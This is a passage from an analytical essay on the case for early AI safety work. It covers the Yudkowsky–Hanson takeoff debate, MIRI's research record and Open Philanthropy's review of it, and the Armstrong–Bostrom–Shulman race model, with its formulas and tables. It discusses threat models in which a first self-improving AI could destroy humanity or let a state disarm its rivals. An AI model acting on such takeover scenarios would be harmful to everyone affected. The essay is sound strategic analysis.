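If Hanson was right, the argument for starting early is much less persuasive. People could study weaker systems, see how they fail and correct them before stronger ones exist. Many more researchers would join once the problem was visible, so work by a few people in 2008 would make up a smaller share of the total.

Hanson told Yudkowsky that someone should be working on such plans even if the chances were rather small, and that he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. But he worried that people who overestimated the chance would neglect other important futures, and he asked whether thinking about the problem could wait until it appeared. In a later post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he wrote that foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk at that time. According to a summary of a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin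 Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he expected to see concrete signs of problems before it was too late.

But progress spread across many firms can still be fast. In the debate, Yudkowsky described Hanson as expecting the next great innovation to make the economy double every month. Such an economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even with no need to fear one secret project, people would have very little time to learn from their mistakes.

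### Did public progress work as a warning?

AI's progress was visible over several years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. By early 2023, such models answered questions fluently but did little better than random guessing on science questions that required extensive reasoning. By March 2025, they outscored experts with doctorates on these questions. The computing power used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

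This record counts against the claim that people lacked only the knowledge to build powerful AI. Developers also needed huge numbers of chips, and outsiders could see the data centres. The record also weakens the argument from a glut of hardware, since companies were using increasing amounts of computing power to develop each new system. But they can still run many copies of a system once they have trained it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of near-frontier AI systems that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year.

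The record is much less informative about a hard takeoff. Humans did most of the AI research between 2019 and early 2025, so those years do not show how fast AI improves when it does most of the research itself.

Someone who decided in 2008 to wait for a clear sign before starting might have taken the fluent models of early 2023 as that sign. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. If it arrived in 2035, the person would have had about twelve years, enough for work that needed a ten-year lead time but not for work that needed twenty. They would also have had to recognize the sign. Larger training runs improved familiar abilities fairly predictably, but new abilities often appeared in subtle and surprising ways. People could therefore see from rising scores that AI was improving, but not what it would do next.

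MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 argument for preparing early relies on Yudkowsky's premise about speed but not his premise about surprise. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. People and institutions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that they would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide in 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until AI can help, but they think others, such as reaching agreements to share power once AGI arrives, must be dealt with beforehand.

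*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a LessWrong reply to Hanson, suggests that people can consider safety work urgent without believing in foom if they think the signs that should prompt it have already appeared. It gives the example of the researcher Paul Christiano, who did not think foom highly likely but still considered the work urgent.

Measurements may also fail to give warning when they matter most. Ord showed that measuring progress over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth. Near the threshold, tiny differences can change the outcome, and existing measures of AI's abilities are rough. He also warned that if AI speeds up its own development, each new model may be a larger jump from the last, which would deprive people of the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. He suggested that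 governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show outsiders whether the rounds of development were getting shorter, though not how short they could become.

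## How long would the safety theory take?

A short warning is a problem only if preparation takes longer than the warning lasts. Yudkowsky argued in the closing pages of his 2008 chapter, drafted in 2006, that it would. He did not estimate how long the whole task would take, but he thought training the researchers alone would take about ten years.

Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could leave the work until the end. If someone builds a mature AI that really is Friendly, he reasoned, people must have been working on its friendliness for years, because they can't invent that property when they first need it and add it to a finished design. Neural networks had grown more powerful over decades, but their users could not tell how they reached decisions. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, produced code that did what its makers asked in the cases they tested,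 and perhaps something else too. He thought neither technique suited an AI whose goals had to survive repeated self-modification. His nightmare was a field full of powerful public methods that could produce only unfriendly AI, so that safety would mean redoing thirty years of work.

On this view, the theory has to be ready while designers are still choosing their methods. Developers have since built the most capable AI systems from neural networks, a path he had warned about. Whether anyone can make such systems safe without starting again is still disputed.

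Yudkowsky still held this view when he and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. The transcript is *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some unknown AI project thirty years later with results that would make its system safe. Steinhardt thought this too stark and described a "sliding scale", where the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in development someone can add the result. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but researchers then have to persuade many more AI developers to cooperate.

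Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a vision system that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky largely accepted this for perception, but he worried about the parts that choose actions, especially changes to the AI's own code. If a system selected its policies by trial and error and used them to modify itself, he thought people could get something useful out of it "maybe with an additional 50 years of research." So even for Yudkowsky, the lead time depended on what kind of AI other people built.

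### The ten-year rule

Yudkowsky believed most of the knowledge needed to begin already existed but was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, information theory, evolutionary biology, evolutionary psychology, cognitive psychology and AI itself. No university taught the combination, so there was no large pool of researchers ready to make progress.

Yudkowsky then appealed to the "ten-year rule", which he took from a 1981 book by the psychologist John Hayes. According to the rule, nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart composed symphonies at four, but took another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. Yudkowsky concluded that people who were going to make progress on Friendly AI had to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them.

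The ten-year rule is a good argument for starting early because extra money does little to shorten training. A thousand students can train at once, but each still needs ten years. It is less clear when the ten years begin. A thirty-five-year-old mathematician may have completed most of them already, or may have to start over if Friendly AI is different enough from mathematics. The rule also gives only a minimum time for training, and doesn't cover how long the trained researchers would then take to develop the theory.

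Training people early also has a limit that Yudkowsky did not discuss. Someone who started in 2008 at age twenty-five would be seventy-seven in 2060. If AI is that far off, the first generation helps mainly by writing the missing curriculum and teaching the next generation.

### Would early work produce "anti-science"?

Yudkowsky considered the practical objection that Friendly AI is important but people know too little to work on it yet. On this view, an early attempt would fail or produce what he called "anti-science", a mess of false solutions.

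He thought this worth worrying about and partly agreed. If the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation offered $100 million for the study of Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would at once rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. They would not be truly interested, since they had shown no curiosity before someone offered to pay them. While the subject was unfashionable, one could at least assume that people who talked about it cared about it. He wanted considerably more funding than existed, in the form of multi-year grants for unproven young scientists who had come to the problem on their own, but he feared that a Manhattan Project would mostly add noise.

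Yudkowsky gave no example of a field that sudden funding had spoiled, so this is a guess about incentives. If it is right, it strengthens the argument for starting early, because a government that became alarmed at the last minute could not get a theory quickly by spending money.

One of his two replies to critics who thought no progress was possible was to ask how long they had studied before deciding this. He argued that no single person can learn enough science to know what it isn't ready for. This reply is weak because it applies equally to anyone who is confident that science is ready.

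His other reply was that a risk remains even if people can't manage it. People who are too ignorant to make progress still need Friendly AI, and they should look for the fastest way out of their ignorance. The logic is sound, but needing a solution doesn't make anyone able to find one. Yudkowsky gave the best illustration a few paragraphs later, when he asked how a tenth-century peasant was supposed to invent a cure for tuberculosis. His reply does justify work that would help people become able to solve the problem, such as stating it precisely, gathering the scattered knowledge and training people, none of which requires $100 million.

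### Choosing what to do first

Because later researchers would be better informed, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted early effort to go to work whose benefits compound. In the web version of the paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained that they meant research that can guide other choices or that involves a lot of incremental work. They suggested four programmes:

- **Friendly AI.** Computer scientists would study designs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals. They could begin with idealized models such as the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and extend these towards realistic cases.
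- **Stable brain emulations.** Neuroscientists would investigate copying the brains of particular people, whose motives are known, into computers. Evolutionary theorists would look for ways to prevent dangerous competition among the copies, and social scientists would work on the laws.
- **Models of AI risk.** Researchers would use game theory, economics, computer security and evolutionary analysis to work out how AI might grow and where it might go wrong.
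- **Institutional improvements.** This covered the biases that distort thinking about catastrophes, better forecasting and risk analysis, ways of combining expert opinions, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race.

They described the Institute as too small to do all this research and hoped to get it started by drawing in outsiders.

The two kinds of compounding give different reasons to start early. A good model of the risks can redirect all later work, so it is more useful the sooner it exists. Incremental work has to start early only if its steps must be done in order and each takes a long time.

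In July 2014, Ord examined this difference more closely in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He started from what he called nearsightedness, which means that people see distant threats poorly, so work on them may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. He weighed this against the value of choosing a better direction, improving one's own abilities, and attracting more people and money, all of which bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. He also considered "serial depth", the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next, but was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

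Ord thought that specific research done immediately could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures are guesses, and he assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. But they suggest that Friendly AI theory, the Institute's favourite of its four programmes, was the hardest to justify as early work. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

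### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a long lead time combines with an uncertain date. Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that this gives it a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. The yearly chance is then about 0.53%, and AI does not become more likely than not to have arrived until about 132 years from now. Suppose also that a safety theory takes twenty years, perhaps ten of training and ten of research, and is useless until it is finished. If work starts after a delay of d years, the chance that AI arrives before the theory is

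1 − 0.9^((d + 20)/20).

Starting now leaves a 10% chance that AI comes first, compared with 14.6% if work starts in ten years and 19% if it starts in twenty. So even assuming AI is probably more than a century away, waiting ten years adds 4.6 percentage points of risk. The rest of the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Start now | Start in 10 years | Start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
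| As above | 10% | 14.6% | 19% |
| The theory takes 5 years | 2.6% | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Each year of waiting shortens the work by six months | 10% | 12.3% | 14.6% |
| The yearly chance rises steadily from zero, with the same median | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| AI is certain to arrive in year 132 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, the time needed to develop the theory has little effect on how much risk a delay adds. A theory that takes five years is much safer than one that takes twenty, but waiting ten years to start adds about five percentage points of risk in both cases. The added risk depends mainly on the chance that AI arrives in any given decade.

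The model leaves out the possibility of warning. If people can expect some warning, the lead time matters more, because a short enough task can wait for clear signs.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. That assumption gives next year the same chance of AGI as any year a century from now, although nobody in 2008 knew how to build AGI and several discoveries probably had to come first. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises, a ten-year delay adds only about two points, even though the median date is the same. If AGI is certain to arrive in year 132, the delay adds nothing. So the median matters much less here than the probability a person gives to AGI arriving in the next few decades.

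In the third row, later researchers work faster, which halves the harm from waiting. If each year of waiting saved a full year of work, waiting would do no harm.

All these figures assume that the finished theory is correct and that whoever builds AI uses it. If the chance of both is only one in ten, the benefit of starting ten years earlier falls from 4.6 points to about half a point. The figures also assume that nobody else would have started in the meantime.

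A long lead time can also discourage work on the theory. If the theory takes twenty years, starting today can't help in the 10% of cases where AI arrives sooner. Someone worried mainly about those cases should look for work that takes less time.

### What the Institute's research produced

The Institute was slow to act on its own argument. MIRI (2024), a history of its strategy, says that its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning, and that it turned to a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations in 2013. MIRI (2025), an appeal to donors, describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. The 2024 account is more detailed and matches what Muehlhauser said in the 2013 conversation. Finding people first was reasonable under the ten-year rule, but full-time theoretical work began about twelve years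 after Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

Agent Foundations was research on how an ideal agent should reason about itself, its surroundings and mathematics. In 2016 MIRI announced its "Logical Induction" paper, which gives a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlighted two newer frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without treating a fixed boundary between it and its environment as basic. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. A complete theory of safe AI might need tools like these, but none is a method developers can apply to make an AI safe.

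Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside assessment of the Institute's research in 2016. It asked the Institute for its best recent results and received five, produced over about eighteen months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, and one of the funder's staff spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. The advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if developers reached transformative AI through deep learning within twenty years.

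The funder called its assessment uncertain, with good reason. The funder had asked for work by newer staff, which may not have been the Institute's strongest. The Institute had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for a long exchange. If so, an outsider can learn little from their reaction. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic. Still, MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were generally reasonable, although some needed more discussion.

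The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive, but in 2016 very few people could have supervised one. This supports Yudkowsky's point about the missing curriculum.

Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered giving. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* recorded a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

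### The Institute's later verdict

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. The Institute's theory was still unfinished. That year they began a new line of research, looking for foundations for AI that would not depend on standard machine learning.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work went slowly. Soares described the field as working under a deadline, so researchers on a slow enough project do better to drop it and try another. This follows from the lead-time argument, though the argument's early supporters did not stress it. When the expected date of advanced AI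 moves closer, a long project that was urgent ten years earlier may no longer be worth continuing.

In January 2024 MIRI's leaders judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. They said that people, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was required. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers a few months earlier, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. A twenty-year theory begun in 2013 would be ready in 2033, about a year after the median forecast, but MIRI did not think the research was only a year behind. In December 2024 it wrote that its own research and the field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

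This verdict comes from people with strong views about what a solution must look like. They thought most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming the central difficulties away, and anyone who rejects that view will count more of the field's work as progress. One reader of the January statement also doubted that slow progress meant the problem would take long to solve. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein changed the concepts within a few years, and the reader thought something similar could happen with alignment within ten years.

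The record gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the safety theory would take a long time to develop. He first wrote about Friendly AI at book length in 2001, and by 2024 nobody had a theory that the Institute considered adequate. But few people worked on the problem for most of those years, so this is evidence only that the theory takes a long time with so few people working on it.

Whether the early work shortened the lead time is a separate question. If researchers finish a theory in 2045 and would have finished in 2050 had nobody started before 2015, the early work saved five years. If they discard all of it and finish in 2050 anyway, it saved nothing, although the task was just as long. Nobody has finished a theory yet, so nobody can measure the difference directly.

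Some indirect evidence suggests that early work helped. Open Philanthropy credited the Institute with writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Conversations with the Institute also contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to investigate AI risk, which later brought money to other researchers. These benefits compounded, but they came more from explaining the problem and interesting other people in it than from theorems. The Institute may also have done some harm. Open Philanthropy believed that the Institute's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with the Institute.

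People still disagree about the theory. In the comments on the fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee, giving a personal opinion, called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a later research push had produced essentially nothing. A critic objected that Yudkowsky had formed his views before deep learning and had barely changed them since. The employee answered that the argument that AI is dangerous had never depended on how people built it. Even if that is right, the lead time for safety work does depend on how people build AI, since a safety method has to work on the systems they build.

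The Institute began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, though it still runs a small programme. Since 2023 it has put most of its effort into persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, so that researchers have more time.

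## What did the fear of careless rival projects add?

If everyone able to build advanced AI is willing to wait for a safety theory, the theory can take decades without creating an emergency. It hardly matters whether they could have built the AI in 2020 or 2080. People would die during the delay, as Yudkowsky had stressed in 2000, but humanity would survive. If some rivals are careless, waiting no longer delays advanced AI until the theory is ready. The AI arrives when the first capable project finishes, and a project that skips safety work will usually finish sooner than one that does it.

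Having more projects also makes an early arrival more likely. Suppose each project is equally likely to finish at any time between 2020 and 2060. With one project, AI has even odds of existing by 2040. With two independent projects, it reaches even odds before 2032, and with ten, before 2023. Real projects share hardware and published ideas, so their dates would cluster and the effect would be smaller. A forecast of when anyone will first build AGI should already include this effect, so the race is not a reason to move that forecast earlier. But the race does change what a safety project has to achieve, because its theory must be in use at whichever project finishes first. If a careful group holds back, it delays AI only until the next group succeeds.

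### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a task. He thought raising $100 million would be hard, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

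This choice depends partly on when someone expects AI to arrive. Yudkowsky thought a majoritarian strategy could sometimes work for people who had decades to build a movement, though he warned that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. Such a strategy is therefore a more serious option for someone who expects AI in sixty years than for someone who expects it in fifteen.

He argued that the right strategy for AI depends on how much harm an unfriendly AI can do and how much protection a Friendly one can give. He regarded both as facts about what is possible, which people can't choose any more than they can choose the speed of light.

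| What an unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AI can do | Which AIs must be Friendly | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited damage | A majority can protect people from a minority of unfriendly AIs | Most of them | Majoritarian |
| Limited damage | A single one, with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly AIs | At least one | Local and easy |
| Destroy humanity, if it is first past some threshold | Prevent later disasters, if it is first past the threshold | The first | Local and very difficult |
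| Destroy humanity, whenever it appears | Too little to stop it | Every one | Unanimous and hopeless |

He illustrated the hopeless case with a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. He made the same objection to building AIs that deliberately stay below a fixed level of ability. Unless these AIs can stop others from building a stronger one, someone eventually will.

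Yudkowsky called the very difficult local case a first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome depends mainly on the first mind to reach some key threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He thought sharp jumps in ability were likely, so he planned for this case and concluded that the first AI must be Friendly. Somebody had to get it right on the first try, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. If the jumps did not happen, he thought that people could switch to making most AIs Friendly and that the technical work would still be useful.

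His example of a first mover was the human species, which reached technology slightly before its close relatives and ended up with all of it. The example is weaker than it looks, because rival AI projects can read each other's research papers and hire each other's engineers, which chimpanzees can't do with humans. Hanson expected leads to shrink for this reason. Waiting to switch to a majoritarian strategy until AI is seen to be improving slowly may also leave too little time, if a movement takes decades to build.

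Yudkowsky applied the same classification to technologies in general. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and halting one tends to require everybody's cooperation. This made building a safe AI look more practical than preventing an unsafe one.

### Why better hardware makes rivals more dangerous

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because of the race against nanotechnology. In 2008 he still wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, but partly for a new reason. Nanotechnology could supply enormous computers, which would make AI easier to develop but no easier to make Friendly.

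Ordinary progress in hardware has a similar effect. With more computing power, a project can use trial and error in place of some of the understanding of intelligence it would otherwise need to build an AI. Yudkowsky's "brute-force" seed AI had relied on this too. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. But a builder who finds a working mind by searching may not know what goals it has. As computers improve, people who know less become able to build AI, while the knowledge needed to build it safely stays the same.

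This is a reason to start early that does not depend on a particular year, because the number of possible careless builders grows as long as the theory is missing. However, faster computers also help safety researchers, who can use them to build weaker systems and study how they fail. And if the first advanced AI needs an exceptional amount of computing power, only a few rich organizations can build it, even if doing so takes little understanding. The number of possible rivals then depends on how quickly the cost of computing power falls.

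### Governments as rivals

The most powerful rivals might be states. People who expected an intelligence explosion had often argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt by governments to regulate AI and gain time for safety. They sometimes cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman (2009) took up this dispute in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examining how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison and found that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

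A small lead could matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American programme and Britain had taken part in it. A state with sole access to self-improving AI for a few months might advance by many generations of technology. It might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals, which it probably could not do with a lead of one generation.

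AI development might also cause a catastrophe by accident. An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of finishing first would go mostly to the winner, so each state has an incentive to take more risk than is good for the world. There is little historical evidence on whether leaders would resist that incentive. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether the bomb was worth a serious risk to humanity.

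Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers most optimistic or cavalier about risk would be more likely to lead. This can happen even if every government is honest. Suppose the true risk of some design is 20%, and ten governments estimate it at 5% to 35%. The average estimate may be right, but the government that estimates 5% will tend to go ahead first.

Shulman and Armstrong thought a treaty would be difficult to enforce. AI research had no equivalent of a uranium plant, so inspectors would have to monitor researchers and computers very intrusively. A state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish. They still thought agreement was possible, because it would make every state safer, and early AI systems might make verification easier or give a leading power the means to enforce safety rules on everyone. They also thought that careful, centralised work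 with abundant time could very probably avoid the accidental risks, so their case for urgency relied much more on competition than on the difficulty of the safety theory.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the argument as a game. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

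Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race. If μ is small, a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

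Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was.

Suppose every team has chosen s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

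s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all five took full precautions. All of them would gain from an agreement, but a team that becomes careful alone mostly makes a less careful team more likely to win.

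Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
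| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With the importance of capability at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

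Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous for a related reason. In the model, a team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and one that learns it is only slightly ahead will cut its precautions to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. It is therefore always safest if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This is a problem for arms control, which depends on inspections, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. Their suggested remedies included merging teams, sharing discoveries, and steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

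The model omits much of the argument it was meant to formalise. It includes no dates, so it cannot show whether work should begin in 2013 or 2033. It assumes that the first AI settles everything, so it can't support that claim. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger they are accepting, while Yudkowsky worried mostly about people who did not see the danger.

### Would a reckless team use the theory?

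In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky raised an objection that applies to anyone who develops a safety theory for others to use. He favoured tool AI, which reports its calculations to people instead of acting on them. Some of the Institute's supporters had told him that developers would build AIs that act on their own anyway, to gain power before competing teams did. Karnofsky replied that such a developer would already be ignoring the conventional wisdom of testing a machine thoroughly before letting it act in the world. He saw no reason to expect that person to adopt Friendliness theory, which would almost certainly greatly slow the project. Security measures to stop people from launching unsafe AIs seemed to him a better response than theory.

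This is persuasive for a developer who knows the risk and accepts it. But many careless developers may be wrong about the risk, and they can change their minds. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls more or less persuading one would-be AGI builder that he had to take Friendly AI into account, and that choosing the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm would not be enough. Yudkowsky's own change of mind in 2002 is an even better example.

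A theory might also help a team that keeps racing, if it makes safety less of a disadvantage. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If a better theory halved that loss, this would have the same effect as doubling μ. For five bitter rivals who don't know any team's capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. So Karnofsky's objection is strongest against a theory that requires a slow, completely different design, which is the kind Yudkowsky thought necessary.

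### Could the Institute win the race?

The Institute could avoid having to persuade others by building the AI itself. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said the Institute existed because "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter transcribed these words under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 forum post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had begun arguing against the plan in 2004. Another commenter, who had known the Institute's researchers for about a decade, disputed that building the AI itself was ever the main plan. He remembered the plan as making progress on the technical problem, building a field that could help, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. The video is good evidence of how Yudkowsky saw the Institute's purpose around 2011, but weaker evidence of what the staff did each day.

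Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala doubted in 2013 that the Institute could lead in building AI as well as in safety theory. A small group could lead in the theory because few others worked on it. In building AI, the Institute would face much larger competitors, and it would be slower than a careless team of equal skill. In the race model with μ = 2, a team that insists on complete safety has a one in eight chance of beating a single rival that takes no precautions, and a one in 160 chance against four such rivals.

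The forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argued that powerful militaries were unlikely to let private AI research continue indefinitely, and that the United States would at some point confiscate a leading project. Exceptions included an unexpected takeoff and developers who hid successfully or moved to a country beyond the government's reach. The post also warned that publicity about an AI arms race could accelerate one.

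### Did the strategy speed up AI?

Wei Dai argued in 2025 that the plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI had predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He thought the plan had also made it very hard for advocates of pausing AI development to attract attention and resources.

The Institute has documented links to these companies. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg, who doubted that a safety-first project could win a race, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

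The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Dai had conflated two decisions, trying to build Friendly AI and publicizing the importance of superintelligence. The introduction to Thiel was part of the publicity and networking, and the Institute could have done either without the other. The talk in 2000 was neither, since Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was especially dangerous. Byrnes guessed that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had expected the Institute to fail to build anything powerful, so he was not founding a company to beat it. Byrnes also noted that DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

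Byrnes's distinction is sound, though he described his comment as a quarter devil's advocacy. There is fairly good evidence that publicity and personal contacts brought people and money into AGI, but much weaker evidence that the plan to build AI provoked a race. Nobody knows how much later the companies would have found other founders and investors, and the neural-network methods they used came mostly from researchers outside this circle.

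Even if publicity did bring AI closer, it might have been worthwhile, depending on whether it brought a usable safety theory forward by more years. If it brought the theory forward by ten years and AI by three, people would be better prepared. If the theory were still unfinished when AI arrived, they would have lost three years of preparation, and any benefit would have to come from partial results and from having more people working on the problem. Byrnes had mixed feelings, but leaned towards telling people when their lives are at risk. Dai himself had urged the Institute in 2004 to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI.

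Dai also objected that a small team working quickly and in secret could not justify enough confidence to switch on its AI, even if the technical problem turned out to be easy. Researchers have found flaws in widely used cryptographic systems years after proofs of their security were published, and those systems are simpler than an AI and had the whole field checking them. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious enough to recognise this and never launch, and reckless if it launched anyway.

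Shulman had given a partial answer about fourteen years earlier, in a comment that a reader quoted in the 2025 discussion. He wrote that one main purpose of a small Friendly AI team was to have people who could abandon a design they could not show to be safe. The reader thought the Institute had done this when it gave up its confidential research. But abandoning a design does not remove the rivals, so the team still needs another way to prevent disaster.

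Dai's preferred alternative was to delay AI and invest in producing more exceptionally intelligent people, for example by embryo selection, to work on safety. Byrnes objected that such people would also speed up dangerous AI, as existing geniuses had. He thought that almost any other project to build superintelligence, including a large official one, would share the defects Dai listed, and that a bad plan can only be judged against the alternatives.

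The race argument has spread beyond the Institute. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* restates a version in which safety advocates who try to slow AI mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers finish first. *Against racing to AGI* responds to people who want powerful nations to speed up AI development for similar reasons. It argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to work.

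Yudkowsky no longer accepts the argument for building AI before careless rivals do. He and Soares write in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that it does not matter who wins, because nobody understands AI well enough to give it good goals. If a careful team is almost as likely as a careless one to cause a disaster, beating the careless team achieves very little. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology tended to require an impossible unanimity, but he and Soares write in the supplement that stopping the race to superintelligence "might not even be all that hard".

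## Did the size of the stakes make the date matter less?

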